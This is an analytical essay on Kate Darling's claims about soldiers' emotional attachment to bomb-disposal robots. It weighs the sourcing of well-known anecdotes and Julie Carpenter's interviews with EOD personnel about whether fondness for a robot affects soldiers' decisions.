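# Kate Darling on soldiers' emotional attachment to bomb-disposal robots

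## Bomb-disposal robots and the stories soldiers tell about them

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American soldiers gave some of their bomb-disposal robots names, ranks and unofficial medals, and a few reportedly mourned robots that were destroyed by bombs. Kate Darling, a researcher in robot ethics and human-robot interaction, takes these reports as evidence that people bond with machines they know are not alive. She also considers such bonds dangerous, because armies buy these robots to keep people away from bombs, and a soldier who feels bound to protect a robot defeats that purpose.

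Darling came to the subject from law and economics. She finished a doctoral thesis on copyright at ETH Zurich in 2014 and afterwards taught a robot ethics course at Harvard Law School with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. She has long worked at the MIT Media Lab. In October 2023, *Kate Darling on the future of robotics and AI ethics* (Oitzman, 2023) listed her as both a research scientist at the lab and vice president of AI ethics research at the Boston Dynamics AI Institute, which she was then joining.

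"Attachment" here means an emotional bond with a robot, shown for example by grief at its loss or reluctance to put it at risk. Anthropomorphism is the looser habit of attributing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. People can easily anthropomorphize a machine without being attached to it, as when they swear at a printer. Several of the stories below are hard to interpret because they could show either.

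### What the robots are for

Explosive ordnance disposal (EOD) is the military work of finding, examining and making safe bombs, mines and other explosives. Before the Iraq war, it carried little prestige. P. W. Singer, a defence analyst whose *Wired for War* (2009) is the source of much that people repeat about soldiers and robots, writes that teams then usually arrived after the fighting to clear old ammunition. In Iraq, they faced improvised explosive devices (IEDs), which were home-made roadside bombs. Singer counts 5,607 roadside bomb attacks in the first year of fighting and nearly 2,500 a month by 2006. A team on a typical tour answered more than six hundred calls.

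Troops who found or heard of a suspicious object called in bomb-disposal specialists. The specialists stayed out of range and sent a robot to film the device or dispose of it, according to Scientific American's *Are Military Bots the Best Way to Clear Improvised Explosive Devices?* Two models did most of this work. The PackBot, made by iRobot, the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, weighed 42 pounds by Singer's figures and cost just under $150,000. It ran on tracks that could tilt to climb stairs, and its arm carried a zoom camera and a gripper. The TALON, made by Foster-Miller, weighed just over 100 pounds and looked like a small tank with a camera mast.

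The MARCbot was cheaper. According to StrategyPage's *Ten Percent of the Troops Are Robots* (2006), infantrymen who were tired of waiting for EOD teams had begun mounting wireless cameras on toy trucks and driving them up to suspected bombs, and the Army responded by buying the $8,000 robot for convoys and patrols. Its users were therefore often not bomb-disposal specialists.

All three robots were essentially remote-controlled. The PackBot could retrace its own route, but an operator normally drove it. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an Air Force team southwest of Baghdad loading a TALON with plastic explosive, guiding it to a roadside bomb by laptop and blowing the bomb up. Soldiers might later credit such a robot with courage, but its operator had chosen to send it forward.

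Soldiers send a robot to an IED because the blast can harm people far away. Singer writes that a person may need to be fifty yards away to survive and as much as half a mile away to escape injury. After one PackBot was destroyed, the Navy chief petty officer in command of its team e-mailed iRobot with thanks and a consolation: "When a robot dies, you don't have to write a letter to its mother." The robots were tools, valued for a task that might destroy them, and the military planned for damage. At Camp Victory in Baghdad, a workshop rebuilt broken robots from surviving parts, as Trevino (2007) reported for the Army in *Saving Robots to Save Battlefield Lives*.

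### The colonel and the stick insect

The oldest of the famous stories comes from a test ground at Yuma, Arizona, not Iraq, and doesn't involve an EOD team. Joel Garreau opened a Washington Post article with it in May 2007. Mark Tilden, a robotics physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had built a five-foot robot, modelled on a stick insect, that cleared mines by stepping on them. It lost a leg with each mine it set off, then righted itself and carried on with the legs it had left, until it was dragging itself along on one. Tilden was delighted, but the Army colonel in charge could not bear to watch, stopped the test and called it inhumane.

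Markconz (2007), in *Robots are a soldiers best friend*, pasted the passage into a wargaming forum that same month, and the next poster sided with the colonel. Stereophile's *Bonding With the Machine* also shared it with the hi-fi magazine's readers.

Tilden is the only identifiable witness to the test. Garreau attributes to him the claim that the robot worked beautifully, but does not name the colonel or date the test. In *Biomorphic Robots as a Persistent Means for Removing Explosive Mines*, Tilden (1995) was still proposing the method to a naval symposium, with walking prototypes but no minefield results. *Minesweeping robots apply to the US Army* (Arthur, 1996) reported in March 1996 that he was negotiating a contract to sweep an Army testing range, perhaps by the end of that year. The test therefore probably took place in late 1996 or afterwards, and Tilden's memory of it could have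 been a decade old when Garreau wrote it down.

Arthur also recorded that when people called Tilden's machines ugly, he answered that a minesweeping robot must not look cute, because people will get attached to it and then refuse to send it out. Tilden already believed the story's moral before the event it describes. He may have been right, but the story relies on a single witness who expected the outcome, which makes it weaker evidence than its fame suggests.

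It is also an odd case to compare with the Iraq robots. Tilden's machine was autonomous, and he had designed it to keep walking after it lost limbs. Watching it work as designed distressed the colonel because it looked very much like a wounded animal refusing to give up. A PackBot, which runs on tracks under remote control, doesn't give that impression.

Later tellers have changed details of the scene. Hoijtink and Tröstl, in *The Intimacies of Soldier-Robot Relations and the Making of Remote Warfare*, credit Garreau but add a group of soldiers watching, and their colonel shrugs, whereas Garreau's "blew a fuse". Garreau heard the story directly from Tilden, and later tellers got it from Garreau.

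### Scooby-Doo

Garreau's article also contains the best-attested of these stories. Ted Bogosh, then a Marine master sergeant, ran the robot repair shop at Camp Victory; AFCEA, a military electronics association, confirms that he held this job. An EOD technician came in carrying a small box with the remains of a robot he had named Scooby-Doo. According to the passage quoted in Hills's *Robots Are a Soldier's Best Friend*, the largest piece left was the camera head, a few inches across, with a record of the robot's missions painted on the side. The technician was visibly upset and wanted Scooby-Doo back rather than a new robot.

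A reporter published one named man's account of what he saw in his own workshop. An older account comes from iRobot's chief executive, Colin Angle, who told a technology conference in 2006 that soldiers had grieved for a PackBot called Scooby-Doo and that one had begged technicians to fix it because it had saved his life. The NZ Herald carried the Reuters report. Angle had not witnessed these events, and he had an interest in telling the story because his company had gone public a few months earlier and he hoped to build household machines that would stir similar feelings in civilians.

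The wreck survives, and Singer's *Images* includes his own photographs of it at iRobot's offices. Gizmodo's *The Sad Story of a Real Life R2-D2* gives the tally on the head plate as 17 IEDs, one car bomb and one unexploded bomb, 19 in all. Angle had said the robot completed 35 successful missions. Perhaps he was counting outings and the soldiers were counting bombs, or the number may have grown as the story was retold before the conference. In either case, this was a real robot that was destroyed by a bomb, and its team had kept a tally on it.

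Nobody has published the technician's name or his own account, so his reasons are uncertain. By 2009 Singer's version had him in tears, a detail missing from the passage Hills quotes. Grief is the obvious reading, but a man whose life depends on a machine might also want the one that has always worked. Sergeant Michael Maxson of the 737th Ordnance Company, quoted in Reason's *Do Androids Dream They Hear Electric Men and Monkeys in the Jungle*, talked about his unit's "Sgt. Talon" in that way. He said nothing bad ever happened while it was working, so the team always wanted it as their main robot. Once it broke down on a mission and a bomb destroyed its replacement, and Maxson said it was as if the first robot had known. His unit was fond of the robot but also saw it very much as a lucky charm. They promoted it to staff sergeant and gave it three "purple hearts", after the medal for soldiers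 wounded in action.

### The run under fire

For anyone worried about attachment, the most serious story is the one in which a soldier nearly dies for a robot. It is also the thinnest. In May 2009 Live Science's *Real Soldiers Love Their Robot Brethren* passed on a story of Singer's about a bomb-disposal soldier who crossed 164 feet of ground at a run, with a machine gun firing, to bring back a disabled robot. The article gives no name, unit, place or date, and does not say how Singer learned of it. (The strangely exact distance is fifty metres converted into feet, so the original figure was probably a round estimate.)

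Other writers then added or changed details. A review of Singer's book in American Scientist identifies the robot as a PackBot and describes the gunfire as a hail of bullets. The Oklahoma Gazette shortens the distance to 160 feet and, more seriously, reports Singer as saying he "had seen" the soldiers, which makes him an eyewitness rather than an analyst passing on a story. The story passed through at least three parties before reaching the Gazette's readers, and the first, whoever told Singer, is anonymous.

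Even if the run happened exactly as described, it would not show that the soldier loved the robot. A PackBot cost nearly $150,000, and a team without one might have to send a person up to the next bomb. Live Science also mentions in the same article that Iraqi insurgents were capturing EOD robots for their own use. A soldier could have retrieved the robot for any of these reasons without feeling anything for it, though they may have been bad reasons to run under machine-gun fire. Live Science presented the run as an effect of the bond between soldier and robot, but the most important detail missing from the story is the soldier's own explanation.

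### The funeral at Taji

The same Live Science article mentions in passing that EOD teams had given robots promotions, Purple Hearts "and even a military funeral", but does not say where the funeral was held. The funeral that later became famous, if it happened, was at Taji, a base north of Baghdad. The story reached the public through a Reddit comment.

In September 2013, while researcher Julie Carpenter's interviews with 23 explosive ordnance disposal personnel were in the news, Reddit users began swapping robot stories. One user, mastersterling, wrote that "some of the grunts I worked with" had lost a MARCbot, awarded it a Purple Heart and a Bronze Star, and buried it with a 21-gun salute. The commenter added that some people were upset, but that "those little bastards can develop a personality" and they save lives. Schroeder reproduced the comment in *Soldiers on Reddit talk about relationships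 with their robots*. The account appears to be second-hand, since the pseudonymous writer credited the ceremony to other people and did not claim to have attended.

From there the comment spread with little checking. University of Washington Magazine's *Soldiers, robots share a bond, researcher says* repeated it but changed "Taji" to "Tajikistan." The Christian Science Monitor's *For a fallen robot, a 21-gun salute* described robots in general, rather than one robot, as having received Purple Hearts and gun salutes.

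The fullest version appeared nine years later in González's *Requiem for a War Robot* (2022), an essay excerpted from his book *War Virtually*. It describes soldiers and Marines sweating around an open grave in 114-degree heat while a bugle plays "Taps" for a MARCbot named Boomer. The name, the heat and the bugle are not in the comment as Schroeder printed it, and González, an anthropologist, cites no source for them in the essay. He may have had another informant. But he dates the medals to 2013, which suggests he drew on the Reddit comment, because it was posted that year and American forces had by then been out of Iraq for more than a year. He also quotes a Marine who "told me" about an obnoxious robot that kept driving itself into ditches, in words that nearly match another Reddit comment in Schroeder's article. The same Marine may have written that comment and spoken to González. Even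 so, Boomer's funeral cannot count as a second, independent record of the one at Taji.

None of these accounts names a participant, but the funeral may still have happened. Live Science reported a robot funeral four years before the Reddit thread, and there is better evidence for smaller rites. Macmillan's *The Hurt Blocker* (2010) reported that many wrecked robots came home draped in American flags with letters from the soldiers, and quoted one such letter about a robot called Gordon. A mock burial would be consistent with these rites, though it is hard to judge now how serious such a burial was. Soldiers who bury a machine with full honours may be grieving, joking, or both, and mastersterling also recalled naming robots after film actors, one of them as a grim joke.

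### How far the stories reach

Singer defends his reliance on stories like these by comparing it to ethnography, writing that one story is an anecdote, "but a collection of them is data". That would be fair if the stories were independent and had been collected systematically, but most of these come from a few tellers. Garreau's article is the source for both the colonel's story and Bogosh's account of Scooby-Doo. Strange Horizons traces the Sgt. Talon story to the Washington Post in 2007, where Garreau's article also appeared. Singer supplied the rescue story and retold the one about Scooby-Doo. Reporters were also looking for soldiers who loved their robots, so they had no reason to write about soldiers who felt no attachment.

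The published accounts of dislike came from the same kind of source. An exasperated Marine in González's account said his team finally drove their faulty robot over a bomb's pressure plate on purpose.

The stories establish that soldiers named robots, decorated them and talked about them as comrades, and that at least one EOD technician was distressed enough by a loss to refuse a replacement. We can't tell from them how often any of this happened. According to Singer, about twelve thousand ground robots were in service in Iraq by the end of 2008, and Angle said in 2006 that his company's machines there were going on 600 to 700 missions a day. With that many robots and missions, there could be a handful of memorable cases whether attachment was rare among operators or nearly universal.

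## How Darling argues from the stories to human-robot bonding

Darling uses the soldiers' stories to support her claim that people in general respond to robots as if they were alive, even when they know the robots aren't. She says this happens even with robots that weren't designed to be likeable. Her explanation starts from machines that seem to move by themselves, so it doesn't fully explain why soldiers became attached to robots they steered.

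Darling (2012) gives the fullest early version of the argument in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, an article on the robotics blog of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. She drew the article from a conference paper, which she published in the collection *Robot Law* in 2016. Her later talks and her book *The New Breed* keep the same basic argument and many of the same examples.

### From movement to feeling

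Darling first argues that when something seems to move on its own, people credit it with more autonomy and intelligence than it has, even if it is following a simple algorithm. They also attribute intentions to it, or feelings such as joy, pain and confusion. In her TED talk *Why we have an emotional connection to robots*, she says humans are "biologically hardwired" to do this with any movement around them that seems autonomous. She listed two further causes in a talk at Harvard's Berkman Center, according to Zuckerman's notes, *Kate Darling on Robot Ethics* (2013). One is physical presence, since people bond more strongly with objects in the room than with images on a screen. The other is lifelike cues, such as a face that mimics emotion.

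Knowing how the machine works doesn't stop the reaction. Darling's own interest began when she asked a friend to hold her Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur, upside down by the tail. A tilt sensor made it cry, and although she knew exactly how it worked, she soon wanted her friend to set it down, and she petted it until it stopped crying. Her 2012 article describes similar cases. Owners of Sony's robot dog AIBO took it out of the room before they undressed. Students at the MIT Media Lab hung a curtain between themselves and Kismet, a robot face that simulates emotion, because its expressions distracted them. Darling grants that the effect is especially likely in people who know little about how a robot works, such as small children, but these owners and students knew they were dealing with machines.

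But engineers had built these robots to provoke this response, so a sceptic could attribute the response entirely to their design.

### Soldiers and vacuum cleaners

The soldiers are useful to Darling's argument because that explanation doesn't fit them. The PackBot's designers didn't give it a face or program it to whimper. Its users knew it was a machine, and they had a practical reason not to grow fond of it, since they might lose it. In her TED talk, Darling also asks what would make a "hardened" officer react to a robot as she had reacted to a toy dinosaur. The reasoning is that if even he reacts this way, almost anyone will.

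The point about temperament is the weakest part of the argument. Soldiers may be hardened to many things, but they also depend on their equipment for their lives, and they serve in an institution that already awards ranks and medals and holds funerals. Hoijtink and Tröstl quote Singer's view that soldiers come to relate to a robot almost as they would to a human buddy while living through some of the most stressful events possible. If he is right, attachment is unusually likely in a war zone, so soldiers' attachment to robots is poor evidence that everyone else would bond with them too.

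Darling regularly compares the soldiers to people who own a Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner. Owners talk to it and feel sorry for it when it gets stuck under the couch. She told the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Kate Darling*, that over 85 percent of Roombas have names, and that owners who send one in for repair want the same one back. The technician who brought in the remains of Scooby-Doo also wanted the same robot back. Roomba owners don't depend on the machine for their lives or follow a regimental tradition of decorating equipment, so war can't explain their attachment.

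Darling acknowledges that the two bonds differ in strength. In an interview with Kozlov in *What Our Pets Can Tell Us About Our Future With Robots*, she said that people won't treat a Roomba like a dog, but will have "some sort of attachment to it". Her example suggests that mild attachment to robots is common, and the soldiers' stories suggest how strong it can become.

Darling treats attachment to Roombas and to PackBots as one tendency. That is plausible because people behave similarly in both cases, but the attachments could differ in cause as well as strength. Roomba owners risk little, and may become attached because the robot steers itself and so seems autonomous. Soldiers steer the PackBot themselves and may be risking their lives, so their attachment could come from shared danger instead.

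### Horses and other working animals

In *The New Breed* (2021, paperback 2022), Darling argues that people misunderstand robots because they keep comparing them with humans. She suggests comparing them with animals instead. Like robots, animals can sense, decide and act, and their abilities differ from ours. People have ploughed with oxen, sent messages by pigeon and trained dolphins to find underwater mines. Throughout history, she writes, people have treated most animals as tools and products, and some as friends. She expects people to treat robots in much the same way.

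The army acquired bomb-disposal robots as tools, but Darling told Fridman that soldiers treated them "like pets". Her book has a parallel from the First World War, which Atherton retells in *Funeral Rituals For Robot Dogs*. Conscripts who had never worked with horses before the war became so attached to the ones their army supplied for work that they repeatedly risked and suffered injury trying to rescue animals from a burning building.

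The parallel with animals is good for predicting behaviour but much less help in judging whether the behaviour makes sense. A man who runs to save a PackBot doesn't spare it pain, as he would by pulling a horse out of a fire. Darling accepts this difference, writing that robots suffer no differently than a kitchen blender. In a passage Atherton quotes, she worries that institutions are putting robots into "tool contexts" without asking when people will treat them as something other than devices, or what to do when that happens.

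### Protection for things that feel nothing

Darling is best known for suggesting that the law might one day protect some robots from abuse. She thinks today's robots feel nothing, and she bases her case for protection entirely on the people who interact with them, not on any claim that robots deserve rights. *The New Breed*, Marinetto's (2021) review for Times Higher Education, quotes a line from her book: "Even if they themselves can't feel, we might feel for them."

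In 2012 Darling argued that animal law follows human sentiment more closely than biology. Many Americans object to slaughtering horses but not cows, though no biological difference justifies it, and campaigns to save the whales attracted little interest until the public heard recordings of whale song. If people protect the animals they relate to, they may also come to want protection for robots they relate to. Her second argument comes from Kant, who held that a person who is cruel to animals becomes hard towards people too. By similar reasoning, a toddler who learns to kick a robot pet might go on to kick a real cat.

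The soldiers' stories support only the first part of Darling's argument, as evidence that people do relate to robots. The law would probably not cover the soldiers' own robots, because Darling's tentative definition of a protected robot covers machines "specifically designed to socially interact with humans". She noted that it might miss military robots, which engage people "by accident", and listed this as a difficulty because people might want those robots protected too. This exclusion seems more like an advantage, because a law against destroying bomb-disposal robots would forbid armies to use them for their purpose.

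Darling has become more cautious about the Kantian part of the argument. In the 2013 talk she described a woman who had asked whether being willing to torture a robot made her a bad person. Darling's answer was yes, according to Zuckerman. But she told Selinger (2021), in *How We Treat Animals Will Inform Our Future With Robots*, that the link between cruelty to robots and cruelty to people was an unanswered empirical question. She said campaigners in the 1800s had made the same argument about animals without evidence, and that it caught on partly because of prejudice against the lower classes. She still predicts that laws will protect some lifelike robots, but she does not present this as "the best path". *New Breed* (2023), a review of her book in the Journal of Human-Technology Relations, questions whether the inconsistent ethics of how people treat animals is desirable. Darling has the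 same doubt. She told Kozlov that people might care more about a fluffy robot seal than about a living slug, which she gave as an example of hypocrisy.

### Who is steering?

In her 2012 article, Darling called the robots that soldiers named and decorated "autonomous" and attributed the soldiers' fondness to "their autonomous behavior". That is a poor description of the remote-controlled PackBot and TALON. *The New Breed* uses the more careful phrase "partly autonomous tool". MIT Media Lab's *What interacting with robots might reveal about human nature*, a report on her talk at the Aspen Ideas Festival, describes the bomb-disposal robots as neither anthropomorphic nor autonomous, in the reporter's words rather than hers. If that description is right, her explanation doesn't account for most of the military stories, though it does fit the colonel's reaction to the walking minesweeper at Yuma.

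Darling's wording suggests the reply that movement only has to *seem* autonomous. Most members of a team are not holding the controls, and to them a robot rolling towards a bomb may well seem to be acting alone. Her book describes a similar illusion at iron mines in Western Australia, where driverless trucks appear to run themselves while people in a control centre nearly a thousand miles away coordinate and monitor them. She doesn't apply the example to bomb-disposal robots, but it would fit the team members who aren't operating the robot. The operator's attachment is harder to explain, because an AIBO owner who understands the software still sees the dog do things unprompted, whereas an operator controls the robot's movements by hand.

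A better reply than Darling's is that a remote-controlled robot can seem to have a will of its own when it malfunctions. The Marine who told González about his team's robot complained that it would accelerate for no reason and "steer whichever way it wanted". His team hated the robot rather than loving it, but they too were treating it as a character. This is only one man's recollection, though, and the robots that soldiers mourned seem to have been the reliable ones.

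Darling could also give movement a smaller part in the explanation. In *Who's Johnny?*, a proposal for a later paper, Darling (2015) wrote that people often assume lifelike movement is a major driver of projection, and she set out to weigh it against names and stories. If names contribute much to projection, soldiers who name a robot may be helping to create their own attachment. UW Today's *Emotional Attachment to Robots Could Affect Outcome on Battlefield* mentions that some operators may also feel the robot is an extension of themselves, which would require no illusion of autonomy. These additions make the soldiers' behaviour easier to explain, but they also make robots less special, since a boat can have a name and a good driver can feel at one with a truck.

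### Canoes, buses and tanks

González thinks soldiers' affection for remote-controlled devices is less odd than it first looks, because people in many places have long given human traits to tools and machines. Melanesian islanders give their canoes humorous nicknames that suit their quirks. Bus drivers in India and Guatemala name their vehicles, "dress" them in bright colours and protect them with images of deities. In the twentieth century, British, German, French and Russian troops talked about tanks, aircraft and ships as if they were people. None of these machines moved by itself, so naming a PackBot might be another example of how people treat vehicles, and not evidence of anything new about robots.

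Darling anticipated part of this objection in 2012. She wrote that people have named their cars for decades, but that the effect is "considerably stronger" with robots that actively and intentionally engage our habit of humanizing things. That may be true of Pleo or AIBO, but it doesn't answer the objection for a PackBot, which by her own account engages that habit only by accident.

Darling's remark to Fridman about vacuum cleaners is a more promising answer. A Roomba and an ordinary vacuum cleaner do the same job, and the most obvious difference is that the Roomba moves around by itself. If people name most Roombas and hardly any ordinary vacuum cleaners, self-movement probably matters. Darling admitted that she had no figure for ordinary vacuum cleaners and assumed it was lower. She is surely right, although people may name a new and expensive gadget for other reasons. Zuckerman records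 a related exchange, in which Andy Sellars of the Digital Media Law Project suggested that stuffed animals would have caused the same distress as Darling's robot dinosaurs. Darling replied that the psychologist Sherry Turkle had found that children distinguish between the two.

Neither comparison involves soldiers. To show that soldiers respond to a bomb-disposal robot in a way they don't respond to a truck, we would want to know how the same team treated both, and the war stories rarely mention the truck. González's objection therefore succeeds against a strong reading of the stories, that robots have a special power to evoke attachment. It doesn't undermine the modest reading, and even supports it, because people who name canoes and tanks know that they aren't alive, which is half of what Darling wants to establish. Darling herself told Selinger that people anthropomorphize even pet rocks.

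### Affection for robots, indifference to people

Hoijtink and Tröstl accept that soldiers feel affection for robots and ask how this affection serves the war. They argue that it gives soldiers a sense of control, some distance from danger and violence, and a feeling of community. They compare it with the abstract language of Cold War defence strategists, which the scholar Carol Cohn studied. In their view, treating a robot as a comrade helps make war "bearable" and thereby possible. They contrast this affection with the moral distance that modern armies keep from local civilians, whose deaths may get none of the ceremony that robots receive. González similarly worries that soldiers may humanize the robots sent to kill people while dehumanizing the people.

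When Fridman raised the idea of practising empathy on robots, Darling mentioned critics who would rather people directed their empathy at humans or animals. She disagreed because empathy is not "a zero sum game". She thinks of it as a muscle that people can train. She made a similar point about dogs when she told Selinger that some psychologists had once wrongly feared that devotion to pets would weaken Americans' bonds with one another.

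That answers the fear that robots use up a limited supply of sympathy, but Hoijtink and Tröstl's argument doesn't depend on the supply being limited. A soldier could have plenty of sympathy and still extend it to the machine beside him and not to the family down the road. Darling's history of animals gives her a better reply, though she doesn't direct it at them. People have always cared most about whatever they find easy to relate to, which is why the singing whale got more sympathy than the slug. A soldier who mourns a robot and ignores a stranger shows the same partiality, which Darling describes without approving of it. On this reading, her account of how the affection arises is compatible with Hoijtink and Tröstl's concern about who benefits from it.

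Their larger claim, that the affection helps to make war possible, has less support. Their examples of affection are the mine-clearing robot at Yuma, some medals and promotions, and a funeral, while their examples of moral distance come largely from armed drones. They cite no operator who felt affection for a drone, but they do cite four former drone operators who in 2015 publicly denounced the killing of children and other innocents. Bomb-disposal robots also fit poorly with an argument about indifference to civilians, since the roadside bombs they clear can kill any passerby.

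## What bomb-disposal personnel told Julie Carpenter, and whether attachment is a danger

Darling worries about soldiers bonding with robots that an army expects to lose, though she doesn't object to people bonding with robots in general. In her TED talk, she said that a soldier's emotional attachment to a robot "can be anything from inefficient to dangerous". In her 2015 proposal, she used nearly the same phrase, with "impairing" added in the middle, and applied it to search-and-rescue and medical robots as well as bomb-disposal robots.

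She doesn't explain in either passage how the harm would happen, but it is easy to imagine. An operator might hesitate to send the robot to a bomb, which would cause a delay or lead the team to send a person instead. Someone might go out to recover a damaged robot, as the soldier supposedly did in Singer's story of the rescue under fire. A team that had just lost a robot it was fond of might be distracted on its next call.

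Hoijtink and Tröstl report that Darling is particularly concerned about soldiers extending the motto "leave no man behind" to robots. The motto means accepting danger for a comrade's sake, so soldiers who applied it to a robot would be accepting the danger the robot was supposed to spare them.

All of this depends on what soldiers do, and the famous stories are poor evidence of that. Carpenter's interviews are better evidence because she asked a group of operators the same questions and recorded the dull and hostile answers too.

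### Twenty-three interviews

In *The Quiet Professional*, her doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington, Carpenter (2013) set out to describe how EOD personnel work with their robots every day. Between March and August 2011, she recruited participants through Facebook, LinkedIn, e-mails to ordnance companies, and fliers in veterans' hospitals and near military bases, offering them $35 each. Her advertisements asked for anyone who had trained and worked with robots in the US military, without mentioning EOD. But word of mouth worked best, and because her recruiting began with a volunteer from the local EOD community, all the participants were EOD personnel. They came from all over the United States. She interviewed 22 men and one woman, aged 22 to 49, with an average of 13 years' service. Fifteen were in the Army.

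Carpenter met nine of the bomb-disposal personnel in coffee shops and spoke to the other fourteen over Skype. Each session took about an hour, including a semi-structured interview of about 40 minutes. She had twelve set questions but could follow up on anything interesting. She asked how the team divided tasks between people and robots, what story about a robot they found memorable, and how they felt about the robot they had worked with longest. She also asked them to define "robot" in a questionnaire beforehand and again at the end of the interview.

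Carpenter and a fellow doctoral student then coded the transcripts separately, attaching short labels to the answers so that they could compare similar ones. They started with 38 labels based on earlier research into human-robot teams, revised them as they read, and grouped the results into themes. Two serving EOD members checked the findings and broadly agreed with her interpretation. One, a team leader, asked her to soften his remark that you "always" have problems with robots by changing "always" to "can".

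### Machines with names

Every participant defined a robot as a tool, a device, a machine or something mechanical. Rashad, an Army staff sergeant, said they used robots "because they're expendable". (Carpenter gave the participants false names, and the robots too. She explained to Holland Michel, in *The Professor of Robot Love*, that EOD is such a small field that a robot's real name could have identified its operator.)

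Many of them had nevertheless named their robots. Brady, an Army sergeant, talked to his TALON, Elly, while using it to take bombs apart, and called the robots "kind of part of the family, almost". Connor's team slept in a truck so crowded that the TALON lay in the aisle, and the youngest man named it Danielle so that he would have a woman to cuddle at night. After a bomb destroyed Danielle, the team voted on a name for the next robot. Wade called his robot Fido and looked after it as carefully as he did his team members, partly for the selfish reason that if it broke, "it was your turn" to approach the bomb. Jed, a Navy senior chief, recalled that a young team full of pranksters named its robots, while in an older team the idea never came up.

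When they lost a robot, they often felt several things at once. Jed was angry at losing a capable tool and a little melancholy, but also happy that the bomb had hit the robot and not the team. "Poor little fella," he added. Ben, an Air Force staff sergeant, felt some loss too, but far less than he would if a friend were wounded. He remembered a colleague who had brought the remains of a robot back to base. The next day there was a sign outside with the man's name and the words "Why did you kill me?"

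Other participants dismissed the idea of attachment. Aaron, from the Army, said that if his team felt anything towards a robot it was "anger and frustration", because robots often lost contact with the controls and occasionally started spinning in circles for no reason he could find.

Carpenter calls this mixture of attitudes the Robot Accommodation Dilemma, a term covering two patterns in her interviews. Participants regarded robots as critical tools whose abilities and limits they had to know thoroughly. They also defined robots as mechanical while developing ways of treating them as extensions of themselves, as something like a person or an animal, or as an "other" that fitted no category. "Dilemma" seems too strong a word for much of this. Operators who joked about Danielle knew she was a machine, and Carpenter notes that they were usually playful and self-aware when they treated robots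 as people. Her finding supports Darling's modest claim that people can know a machine isn't alive and still treat it as a character.

### The robot as the operator's hands

Self-extension is an operator's sense that the robot is part of them. David, an Army sergeant, called his robot "just an extension of my hands". Simon, a Marine, said you could tell an operator's attitudes from the way the robot worked. When Carpenter asked Jed to design the perfect bomb-disposal robot, he wanted "a full human avatar", with all his abilities and perhaps some bionic improvements.

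Self-extension depends on control, so it could explain why operators become attached to their robots. Darling's explanation, which relies on movement that seems autonomous, doesn't account for this well. Carpenter also cites research by Groom and colleagues (2009) suggesting that people extend themselves more readily into robots that look less human, which would fit a bomb-disposal robot that is a small tracked vehicle with a claw.

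This kind of bond has its own drawbacks. Carpenter told Holland Michel that operators often felt frustrated, or even that they had personally failed, when a robot was unsuccessful through no fault of theirs. The Robot Accommodation Dilemma is still one of the two main themes of her 2016 book, *Culture and Human-Robot Interaction in Militarized Spaces*, but by then she was putting more weight on self-extension. In *Relationships with Robots*, an interview with Lin (2016) about the book, she called self-extension a form of attachment and asked when it might distract an operator "even for a split second". Her dissertation had already listed self-extension among the ways participants spoke about attachment, so this was a change of emphasis rather than a new result.

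It may be a mistake to group soldiers who see the robot as a comrade with those who see it as an extension of their hands. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) criticizes researchers who treat different kinds of relationship with robots as one kind at different strengths. The criticism applies here because the two bonds would probably lead to different behaviour. A soldier might take a risk to save a robot he thinks of as a comrade, but it's less clear why he would take one to save an extension of his hands, since its purpose is to keep his real hands away from the bomb.

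### Whether fondness changed their decisions

Carpenter writes in her summary of findings that danger to the robot "was reported to not affect operator decision-making". This is the most direct evidence against Darling's worry, but it is weaker than it sounds. None of the twelve set questions covered this, so it must have come up in follow-up questions, and Carpenter doesn't say how many people she asked or how many said it had no effect.

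In the exchange she prints, Brady answered "yes and no". He would much rather blow up a robot than a person, and he didn't think he would miss a particular robot, because the team had spares. But each one had quirks, such as looser or tighter controls, and after four months with one he didn't want to learn another from scratch.

Brady's practical reason could explain some behaviour that others interpret as love. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments* describes operators who turn down "a functionally identical replacement" because they want their own robot repaired. Brady didn't think any replacement was functionally identical, and the technician who wanted Scooby-Doo back might have agreed.

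Bomb-disposal personnel also have practical reasons to fetch a robot. The team leader who checked Carpenter's findings told her that a robot may get stuck, lose its connection, or become tangled in the tube used to fire an explosive charge, and then somebody has to go down and retrieve it. Like the run under fire, such a trip is dangerous but doesn't show attachment.

Carpenter was still worried after the interviews. "If you feel emotionally attached to something, it will affect your decision-making," she told UW Today. She inferred this from how she thinks attachment works in general, and her interviewees had told her the opposite. She was also more cautious in her dissertation, where she wrote that she had less information about whether treating robots socially strongly influenced decisions, and recommended further research.

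There are good reasons not to take the operators' word for it. They were proud of controlling their emotions, and one of them, Marcus, spoke of their "unique ability to overly compartmentalize". A man who had let his fondness for a robot endanger a teammate might not admit it to a researcher, or to himself. He might not even have noticed hesitating for a second or two. Carpenter couldn't watch the teams at work, so she had little chance to check what they said.

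On the other hand, these people admitted to coaxing a machine and feeling sad when it blew up, so it would be a little odd if they concealed only this. A stronger reason to believe them is that somebody may have to approach the bomb in person if an operator holds a robot back. Jed said that losing a robot left him "one step closer to having to get out of the truck yourself", and sparing one has the same effect. Operators therefore have a powerful reason not to hesitate, however fond of the robot they are. This reason doesn't apply to recovering a robot that is already stranded, so recovery is the more plausible danger.

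Carpenter's sample was also small. Even if she had picked 23 operators at random and all of them had honestly denied that attachment affected their decisions, it could still have affected the decisions of about one operator in eight, by the usual 95 percent standard. Her participants were also volunteers, and people who answer an advertisement about working with robots may be fonder of them than most. If so, their denials are stronger evidence that attachment doesn't affect decisions. But an operator who had made a bad decision out of fondness had good reason not to volunteer, and one who had died because of such a decision couldn't. The sample could therefore make attachment look more common and less harmful than it is.

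In her TED talk, Darling goes from medals and gun salutes to warning that a soldier's attachment may be dangerous, without mentioning Carpenter's study or the operators' denial. The 2015 proposal doesn't mention them either. Both are short and leave little room for qualifications, but a listener could easily conclude that the stories had shown a danger when they had only shown affection. Newsweek also used Carpenter's interviews selectively. It quoted Brady calling the robots part of the family, but dropped his "almost" and left out what he said about decisions.

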